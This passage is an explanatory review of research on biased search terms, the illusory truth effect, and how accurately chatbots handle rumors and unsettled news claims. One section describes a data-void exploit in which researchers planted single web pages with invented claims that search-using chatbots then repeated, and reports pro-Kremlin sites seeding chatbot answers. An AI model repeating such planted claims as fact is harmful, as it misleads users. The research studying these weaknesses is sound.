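People's online search terms also tend to lean toward what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. The correlations between people's beliefs and the direction of their terms were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. In another study,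 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they were trying to confirm their belief, and leaving them out hardly changed the result.

The wording of a search can strongly affect what people conclude. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, people's beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned phrase on all six topics. The difference disappeared in a check on the caffeine searches, where everyone saw the same results whatever their phrase, so the search results had changed people's beliefs rather than the phrase itself.

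The effect is probably smaller in ordinary life, since most people don't choose such one-sided search terms. The study closest to ordinary use asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine and health. Half then searched with their own words and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own words, each extra point of initial belief predicted 0.64 more points of belief after the search. Among those given the balanced phrase, it predicted 0.55 more, so they held on to their initial beliefs somewhat less.

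The wording of a prompt to a chatbot can affect what people believe after reading the answer. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers that ChatGPT had given to one of two opposite phrases. On gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the phrase, even though the answers also mentioned the opposing view. The answers came from GPT-3.5, an old model, so newer chatbots may respond differently. But nobody could know at the time whether gas prices and crime rates would go up or down, so the experiment is a closer match for unverified claims than most of the research on headlines.

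People were not good at fixing the problem themselves. In a small study of 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between initial and final beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite search would have shown roughly halved the effect of the search term. Changing the chatbot may be easier. In a study of 793 people, each person wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities. Half got an answer from a version of ChatGPT instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and half from a version instructed to cover several perspectives. The second group ended up with a more positive view of aging and found the answers just as useful.

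Leung and Urminsky measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. They also warn that when false information about a topic is common online, broader results will expose some people to more of it. In the bakery example, a user can at least avoid suggesting an answer in the question by asking "Is the bakery closing, and if so, why?" instead of "Did the landlord force the bakery to close?"

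## Why do repeated claims seem truer?

In a survey published in 1945, Floyd Allport and Milton Lepkin asked people about wartime rumors of waste and special privilege. People were more likely to believe the rumors they had heard before, as Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) recount in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. But a survey can't show that hearing a rumor made people believe it, because plausible rumors may spread further and people may better remember rumors they believe.

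Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. Few students were likely to know the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial. The students came back twice, at two-week intervals, and rated a mixture of old and new statements. They became more confident that the repeated statements were true, while their ratings of the others did not change. This happened with both true and false statements.

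Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. Like someone hearing the bakery rumor, the students had no way to check statements that sounded plausible. The main differences are that the answers were already settled and little depended on them.

### How large is the effect?

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found that repetition had a larger effect on truth ratings when researchers compared repeated statements with new ones than when they compared people's first and second ratings of the same statement. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reports these effects as 0.53 and 0.39 standard deviations. Its own analysis of 182 studies with 31,184 participants puts the effect at 0.37, with an uncertainty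 interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, repetition would raise the average rating by about 0.37 points.

The new estimate is corrected for publication bias. Ye and colleagues found that small studies with weak or negative results were suspiciously rare, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect. They also had some concerns about the quality of 139 of the 182 studies, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the effects in those studies did not differ significantly from the rest.

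The effect varies widely between studies. It averages 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia but only 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers did not choose the headlines to be ambiguous, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more careful. Paraphrasing a claim seems to increase belief in it at least as much as repeating it word for word, though only 16 of the 366 estimates involved paraphrases. The effect was still 0.25 when people judged the statements more than a week later.

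Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33. The difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. If the two effects are about equal, repeating true and false claims equally often leaves discernment unchanged. Discernment falls if people hear the false claims more often and rises if they hear the true ones more often.

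### Fluency, familiarity and links in memory

The most common explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process a statement. People read a sentence more easily the second time, and they mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite experiments in which people also judged statements truer when the font was easy to read or the speaker was easy to understand. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which repetition made statements seem less true after people had learned to associate ease with falsehood.

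Another explanation is that people find a repeated claim familiar, forget where they heard it, and assume the source was decent. Nadarevic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read marketing claims that supposedly came from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a TV commercial. Fifteen minutes later, they judged the claims without seeing the sources. People who had forgotten the source rated even the claims from untrustworthy sources as truer than new claims.

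The psychologists Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom instead propose that a statement seems true when the ideas in it fit together in the listener's memory, and that repetition strengthens the connections between those ideas. Each time you hear the bakery rumor, "bakery", "landlord" and "rent" become more closely connected.

One result favors this account over a simple version of the fluency explanation. Nadarevic and colleagues showed people statements that resembled earlier ones in wording but contradicted them. People judged these statements less true than new ones, even though the repeated words should have made them easier to read. The two explanations are compatible, however, because strong connections in memory may make a repeated claim easier to process.

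Relying on repetition is often reasonable. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) point out in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* that people usually hear a true statement more often than any one of its many false alternatives. But repetition is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose two neighbors tell you that the local bakery is closing. The second neighbor's report should raise your belief that it is closing if she has spoken to the baker, but it adds almost nothing if she heard the story from the first neighbor. In both cases, hearing the story again makes it easier to process.

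### How much does each repetition add?

Hassan and Barber tested far more repetitions than most researchers have. In their second experiment, people saw trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times and rated how interesting they were. A week later, 57 people rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a six-point scale:

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
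| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

Seeing a statement once raised its rating by 0.62 points, and seeing it 26 more times added only another 0.61. A logarithmic curve, on which each repetition adds less than the one before, fit the ratings better than a straight line. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were not statistically significant.

All the statements in these experiments were true, so repetition made people's answers more accurate. An experiment with only false statements could have produced the same ratings and looked like evidence of harm.

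DiFonzo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2016 with claims presented as rumors in a story, which is closer to how people come across unverified claims. According to Hassan and Barber, belief in that study rose over as many as nine repetitions, by less each time. But DiFonzo's team used only one statement for each number of repetitions, so the wording of a single rumor could have affected the results.

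Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which people read an interview with the founder of a microcredit program, where the claim that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared up to seven times. Repetition by itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers more likely to think that the speaker was trying to persuade them. This suspicion reduced their trust and partly hid the increase in believability.

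### Does it help to know better?

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Repetition made even these seem truer. The researchers' statistical model suggested that people sometimes relied on how familiar a statement felt even when they knew the right answer.

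Later evidence on whether knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition is mixed. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite a study in which older adults were less affected by repetition when they knew a statement was false, but not when they didn't know the answer. With an unverified claim, the listener by definition doesn't know the answer.

Pennycook and colleagues (2018) showed that repetition also affects belief in false news. They used false headlines that had circulated during the 2016 US presidential election, and found that seeing a headline just once before made it seem more accurate. This happened even when the headline carried a warning tag or conflicted with the reader's politics.

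A claim that seems more accurate after repetition doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (2022) describes an experiment with invented headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. People who had seen the anti-vaccine headlines several times rated their accuracy 2.56 on average, while people who had seen them once rated it 2.18. But the two groups were equally willing to be vaccinated.

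### Does repetition help plausible claims more?

Researchers have often found that repetition has the largest effect on ambiguous statements and little or no effect on absurd ones. This could mean that people resist repetition when a claim is absurd. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019), Fazio, Rand and Pennycook argued instead that repetition makes every claim seem truer by the same amount, but changes fewer answers when nearly everyone already agrees on whether the claim is true.

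Suppose each person who judges a claim has an impression of how true it seems. These impressions vary around an average that depends on the claim's plausibility, and they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A person answers "true" if their impression is above a fixed threshold. If $z$ is the distance of the average above the threshold, in standard deviations, and repetition adds a constant amount $d$, then the shares of people who answer "true" are

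$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{new})=\Phi(z),\qquad P(\text{true}\mid\text{repeated})=\Phi(z+d)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For a claim that half of people believe, $z$ is 0. Many impressions are just below the threshold, so a small push changes many answers. For a claim that only 5% believe, $z$ is about −1.64, and most impressions are too far below the threshold for the push to matter.

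With a push of 0.3, the results are:

| Believe the claim when new | Believe it when repeated | Increase | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4 points | 1.9 |
| 20% | 29% | 9 points | 1.7 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 points | 1.6 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 points | 1.7 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points | 2.0 |

Whether repetition affects plausible claims more therefore depends on the scale. The effect is largest in the middle when measured in percentage points, the same everywhere on the hidden scale, and smallest in the middle when measured in odds. A researcher who reports only one scale can draw any of these three conclusions from the same data, depending on which scale they choose.

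Percentage points are the most useful scale for measuring how many people end up believing a claim. Repetition will change the most minds about claims that people find uncertain, which include many rumors. But it can also matter for absurd claims. If a million people hear one twice and the share who believe it rises from 5% to 9%, about 40,000 more people believe it.

To test their explanation, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook showed people half of a set of 80 statements, ranging from very implausible to very plausible, and then asked them whether each of the 80 was true. Repetition increased "true" answers by about 4 percentage points on average. If repetition makes every claim seem truer by the same amount, "true" answers should increase most for claims that about half of people believe. They estimated that the increase was largest for claims believed by somewhere between 49% and 59% of people,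 which fit their prediction.

In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) considered this weak evidence because the peak could also fall in that range, at about 55%, if the push itself were strongest for claims of middling plausibility. They turned the original simulation into a Bayesian statistical model and compared four possibilities directly: the push is equal for all claims, grows with plausibility, shrinks with it, or is strongest in the middle.

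An equal push explained the data best. In the original data, it beat a push that is strongest in the middle by a factor of 56, and the other two by factors of more than 1,000. In a second dataset, from other researchers, it beat the closest alternative by a factor of more than 100. The estimated push was about 0.3 standard deviations in the second dataset, as in the table, but only about 0.14 in the first, enough to raise belief from 50% to about 55%.

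The first result depends on Aktepe and Heck's starting assumptions about the size of the effect. When they used the same assumptions for all four possibilities, the factor of 56 dropped to between 1 and 2, and in one case the data slightly favored a push that is strongest in the middle. The conclusion from the second dataset stayed the same throughout. They also assume a bell curve, and acknowledge that this kind of data cannot be used to test its exact shape.

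### Conspiracy theories and trivia

An earlier study found that repetition affected belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories. But people found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with, which could explain the gap. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, therefore repeated the study with 36 conspiracy theories and 36 false trivia statements that people had rated about equally plausible. For example, they matched the theory that John F. Kennedy died in an organized conspiracy with the false statement that Gotti was the criminal known as "Scarface".

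The 296 American participants first rated how interesting half of the statements were, then rated the truth of all 72 on a six-point scale. Repetition raised the average truth rating of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two increases was much smaller than in the earlier study and just short of statistical significance.

Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition has a similar effect on both kinds of statement. Their results fit that conclusion but do not rule out a real difference. The increase for trivia was nearly twice as large, and a second analysis found a small but significant gap. The study had only a 41% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. Most statements were somewhat implausible, and the trivia statements were all false, so the experiment could not measure discernment.

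People who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave lower truth ratings overall, but repetition raised their ratings about as much as everyone else's. So the habit of stopping to think, which helps people reject false headlines, may not protect them from the effect of repetition. Zajdler and Schnuerch caution that many experiments measure each person's susceptibility too imprecisely to detect differences between people.

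### What weakens the effect?

Repetition makes a claim seem truer by much less when people judge whether the claim is true the first time they see it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.10 when people had judged truth at first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task, such as rating interest, and 0.47 when they had simply read or heard the statements. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, tested this with news headlines in two experiments with 575 people. People who first rated how interesting the headlines were found them more accurate the second time, but people who first rated how truthful the headlines were did not. The benefit may be short-lived, as Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it faded after about two days.

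General warnings that some statements may be false reduce the effect less reliably. The average effect was 0.34 with a warning before first exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final judgment made almost no difference (0.38 with one and 0.37 without). In the *Peer Review File* published with the meta-analysis, reviewers point to an experiment in which warnings reduced the effect only when people received them at first exposure. They suggest that a late warning adds little because asking people to judge truth is itself a kind of warning.

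Information about a specific claim works better. When people learned at first exposure that a particular statement was false or doubtful, repetition on average made it seem slightly less true than a new statement (−0.18, compared with 0.43 when they received no such information). The method seems to matter:

| What people learned | Change in the effect | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| "False" or "disputed" label | No reliable change | 5 |
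| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Correction right after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Correction after all the statements | −1.12 | 7 |

Ye and colleagues base these comparisons on few estimates, so the order could easily change. The comparisons also involve statements that the researchers could call false or doubtful. Nobody can honestly tell people that an unverified claim is false, and if the claim later proves true, making it less believable will have hurt their judgment.

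### When a chatbot repeats the claim

Someone who asks a chatbot about the bakery rumor has already heard it at least once. They encounter it again when they type the question, and probably once more when the chatbot restates it in the answer. This repetition may make the rumor seem truer, but that is an inference from experiments in which people read statements without a chatbot.

Those experiments suggest that one restatement would have a small effect. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, the average truth rating on a six-point scale rose from 4.27 for statements seen once to 4.51 for statements seen three times, or roughly a tenth of a point for each extra showing. During those showings, participants were rating how interesting the statements were. Someone who asks a chatbot about a claim is already thinking about whether it is true, which should weaken the effect further, at least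 for a day or two.

If the chatbot clearly explains why a claim is false, the correction will probably outweigh the effect of repeating the claim. Reviewers in the *Peer Review File* note that repeating a false claim in order to correct it does not always backfire. In one experiment in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024), people saw false headlines different numbers of times before a correction. The number of times did not significantly affect the accuracy of their later beliefs about headlines they recognized.

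The risk is probably greater when the chatbot can't settle the question. If it discusses the landlord, the rent and the closure for three paragraphs before concluding that nobody has confirmed the story, it repeats the claim without correcting it. A week later, the user may remember the story but not that it was unconfirmed, or may remember reading it in a source that seemed reliable. Nadarevic and colleagues found that a credible source and repetition each made statements seem truer, and that the two effects were additive.

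A chatbot could reduce this risk by stating the claim once, as a question, and saying immediately that it found no confirmation. Ye and colleagues cite research in which repetition did not reliably make headlines seem truer when they were phrased as questions. Paraphrasing the claim probably wouldn't help, since repeating a claim in different words also makes it seem truer.

Repetition may also influence the chatbot. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four language models. Each model played a social media user and read five short news feeds that all contained the same claim, then rated that claim and three new ones. Gemma-3-4b-it rated repeated claims as truer, much as people do, but GPT-5-nano did not. If chatbots that search the web respond like Gemma, finding the same unverified rumor on several pages could make them more likely to call it true,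 even if every page copied it from the same source.

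## How accurate are chatbots about new and unsettled claims?

A chatbot's best answer about a rumor depends on what people have already found out. If someone has refuted the rumor, the chatbot should reject it. If someone has confirmed it, even in a single local newspaper, the chatbot should find that report. If nobody has settled the question, the chatbot should say so. A chatbot can do one of these well and another badly, but most tests so far contain only false claims.

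### How an assistant looks up a new claim

To answer a question about this morning's events, an assistant writes one or more search queries, retrieves pages, chooses which to rely on, and writes an answer, sometimes searching again before it finishes. Each step can go wrong, especially when most of what people have published on the subject is the rumor itself.

A chatbot's search query tends to repeat the user's words, including any mistakes. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots about news the BBC had published the same day. When a question contained a false detail, the chatbots often accepted it and then looked for information that fit.

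Even when the questions were sound, retrieval caused most of the errors. In 39% of 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough to use. In another 33%, it found a page on the same topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi put the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the wrong answers came from English-language pages that put it at 10–12%. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

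There may be no reliable source to check a rumor against. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable information online a data void. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids by making up harmless claims, such as an explanation of why small aircraft at an airshow were all painted red. They published one web page about each claim, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claim. The page appeared in 31% of the answers. Asking in a skeptical tone made no large difference.

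An assistant can treat a claim as confirmed just because many of the pages it finds repeat it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes a 2025 rumor that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux said its tracking data showed that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. But The Telegraph and News.com.au had already spread the claim, it filled search results, and chatbots presented it as fact. NewsGuard gives those two outlets trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100, so preferring reputable sources would not have solved the problem. The assistant would have had to check whether any of the articles contained independent evidence.

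Finally, a chatbot's answer may not show how thin the evidence was. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited an invented page included a warning. Someone looking at a list of search results could at least see that only one obscure site covered the subject.

### How well do chatbots reject false claims?

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. For example, one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access,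 and to four search engines.

The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their answers, and all six rejected the one about the monastery. They failed to challenge a story in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Nearly a fifth of the answers were muddled. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story, which happened 18 of 120 times, or 15%. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did, although Google's summaries got most questions right.

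These failure rates are not fully comparable. A page of search results passed if it contained one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if several others did, which favors the search engines. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their average failure rate on Russian stories.

The muddled answers could still mislead people. When the researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

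The British fact-checking organization Full Fact found more problems when it tested chatbots on newer claims. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own fact-check, and again afterward. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, but without a count of the correct answers, this doesn't give an error rate.

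Full Fact lists 33 errors from before publication, 27 of which involved a picture or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

Chatbots often gave more accurate answers after a fact-check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then got it right, but two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth attributed to the Artemis II moon mission. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor.

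Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, presumably when the fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered on the first day. OpenAI pointed out that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The trial may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots handle written rumors.

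In an earlier case, Grok contradicted itself while a story was developing. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's posts on X from the first days of that conflict. Users asked about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv, and Grok answered 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the answers said it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes said the damage was real and denied it within the same minute, and other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times when rejecting the video, but still sometimes called the footage real.

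Grok also accepted a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate and made the video more plausible, but they weren't evidence that it was genuine.

### Why do the results differ?

Results differ partly because studies score answers differently. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) tested four chatbots on Russian disinformation and found that 5% of 416 answers supported the false claims. It counted every answer that didn't confirm a claim as a success. NPR required a clear rejection, and about a quarter of the answers in its test failed to debunk the story. The 5% is therefore more comparable to NPR's 7% than to that quarter.

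Accuracy also depends on the wording and language of the question. In the 2025 study, 34 answers cited a network of pro-Kremlin websites, almost all in response to questions about obscure details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the available sources.

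A claim's age matters mainly because people have had more time to investigate older claims. Some of the stories in NPR's test were seven months old, whereas Full Fact first asked its questions before publishing its own fact-checks. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chatbots rely heavily on fact-checking sites when they search. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabricated stories. The models rejected a story 93% of the time when a certified fact-checker had debunked it, and 76% of the time when none had.

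That gap may overstate the effect of the fact-checks, since fact-checkers may choose stories that are better known or easier to refute. But Full Fact and DFRLab both saw answers to the same questions improve after a correction appeared, so the fact-checks probably caused at least part of the gap.

### How much depends on finding a fact-check?

In the Stanford-led study *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared how well models check claims from memory, with web search, and with evidence selected by researchers. They tested 15 models on about 6,100 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not enough information".

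The researchers calculated an F1 score for each of the six labels:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of claims given that label by the model that really had it, and $R$ is the share of claims with that label that the model found. The average across the six labels is 1 for a perfect model. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Selected evidence | Search and selected evidence |
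|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

No model scored above 0.38 from memory. The scores are low partly because a model gets no credit for answering "False" when PolitiFact's label is "Pants on Fire". Even so, GPT-4o chose the right label for only 27% of the claims, fewer than the 31% it would have got right by answering "False" every time. Models designed to reason at length before answering did only slightly better. Web search helped the GPT models a lot but not Gemini, which rarely cited a page.

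The selected evidence consisted of six summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the article about the claim was among the six 98% of the time. The high scores therefore show mainly that a model can recognize the relevant article and copy its verdict. Models with web search had a similar advantage, since GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. An unverified claim has no such article. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that models may do worse on it. The models they used are also much less capable than today's.

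### Can chatbots confirm true news?

The study by Suzgun and colleagues is the best evidence on whether chatbots can find true information soon after it appears. For two weeks in February 2026, the researchers used a language model to write 150 multiple-choice questions a day from new BBC articles in six languages. One was about which city was hosting a round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0%).

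When the researchers turned off web search for the American and Canadian questions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Having answer options to choose from also helped. On one day's questions, average accuracy dropped from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

These questions were about details of events that a major broadcaster had already reported, not about whether a rumored event had happened. Suzgun and colleagues expect lower accuracy on news from less prominent outlets. Retrieval failed most often on very local details and on people with little coverage. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% in the other languages, and many of the Hindi failures involved village incidents or local administration. Chatbots would probably miss a true story about a neighborhood bakery, even if a local paper had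 confirmed it.

Web search can also help chatbots find confirmation or correction that a user would not have found alone. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarized a Turkish source that was the only one to debunk a conspiracy theory. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better.

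### Can chatbots tell when the evidence isn't in?

There is much less evidence on this, partly because researchers disagree about how to score a chatbot that leaves a claim undetermined:

| Test | Score for an undetermined answer |
|---|---|
| NPR | Failure |
| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | Failure |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids* | Success, because the answer does not support the false claim |
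| DeVerna and colleagues | Analyzed separately |

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* found that models repeated a fabricated story in only 3% of answers. In another 16%, they left the user unable to tell whether the story was true. Counting those answers as failures makes sense when the researchers know the story is false, but for an unsettled claim, the same answer would be correct. A company that trained its chatbot to do well on such tests could make it too quick to call unsettled claims false.

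DeVerna and colleagues checked whether models chose "Not enough information" when the database failed to return the article about a claim. The models often gave a verdict instead. But the article was missing for only about 3% of claims, so this finding is based on few cases. Some of those verdicts may also have been right, because the models could have learned the answers in training.

In one experiment, Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in questions about real events, for example by attributing a statistic to the wrong organization. They also added the option "Insufficient information to answer" and counted it as correct. Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, although all three had scored at least 88% on the original questions. Claude identified 78% of the false details but often chose a wrong answer anyway. In a normal conversation, pointing out the mistake might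 have been enough to help the user. The experiment is relevant to rumors because many combine a real event with a wrong detail. But news reports already contained the correct details, so it tested whether models can detect a mistake, not whether they can identify an open question.

In the most encouraging example, reported by DFRLab, a post during the Israel-Iran war claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. Grok consistently replied, in more than 170 answers, that it could not verify this. The answers were appropriately cautious, but they could have been more useful by mentioning that the person who posted it had made the same claim earlier as an April Fools' joke.

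When a chatbot reports that it found no confirmation of a claim, it should also explain whether it would expect to find any if the claim were true. Users need this to interpret the result. Suppose you think a claim has a 60% chance of being true, and assume that a search never finds convincing evidence for a false claim. If a major airport had really been destroyed an hour ago, a search might have a 95% chance of finding solid reports, so finding none should lower your belief to about 7%. If a local bakery is closing, there may be only a 10% chance that anyone has written about it, so finding nothing should lower your belief only to about 57%.

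## Does a chatbot's true-or-false verdict make beliefs more accurate?

A chatbot can be accurate without being much help, because people may ignore its correct verdicts or believe its wrong ones.

DeVerna and colleagues ran the first large test of this, comparing fact-checks from a language model with human ones, and registered their plan in advance. They recruited 2,159 Americans who matched the national population on gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real political headlines. Half were true, and half favored each party. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

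People in the control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's answer below each one, and a third could click a button to reveal it. About a year later, the researchers added a fourth group at reviewers' request. This group saw fact-checks by humans.

The answers date from January 25, 2023, when ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that is no longer available. The researchers asked it whether each headline was likely to be true. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. But it labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true. It labeled four as false and gave uncertain answers for the other 13.

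Among people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group (uncertainty interval: 10.0 points lower to 0.9 higher). Among people who could choose whether to look, it was 0.3 points lower. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines.

### Where did the benefit go?

The detailed results don't show a gain on false headlines that ChatGPT's mistakes on true ones then canceled, even though ChatGPT was right about nearly all of the false headlines. The table's third column gives the change in belief among people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers, adjusted for age and education. The last column gives how much each group of headlines contributes to discernment. For example, belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.0 points each, which lowers average belief in true headlines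 by 2.4 points. An increase in belief in false headlines counts as a loss.

| Headlines | Number | Change in belief (points) | Contribution to discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, ChatGPT said true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, ChatGPT unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, ChatGPT said false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, ChatGPT said false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, ChatGPT unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |

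The contributions add up to the overall drop of 4.5 points. Very little gain in accuracy offset the losses, because the 18 correct "false" verdicts didn't lower belief in those headlines. Belief in them rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis, so it may be due to chance. The two increases in belief for true headlines weren't significant either. Only two effects were significant in both analyses, and both made beliefs less accurate. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT called them false, and they believed false headlines more when it was unsure. The second result comes from just two headlines.

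Correct verdicts may have had so little effect because most of the false headlines were satire or wild inventions, such as "Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers". ChatGPT replied that the founding fathers are dead and that nobody can sue them, which readers presumably knew. The human fact-check added that the story came from a satirical website, but human fact-checks barely changed belief in the false headlines either.

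The true headlines were much more like plausible, unverified claims. Many dated from August and September 2022, but ChatGPT's knowledge ended in 2021, so it could only judge them by how plausible they sounded. One said that a company had urged its shareholders to delay a merger with Donald Trump's media business. ChatGPT answered that it knew of no such company and that the story was highly unlikely.

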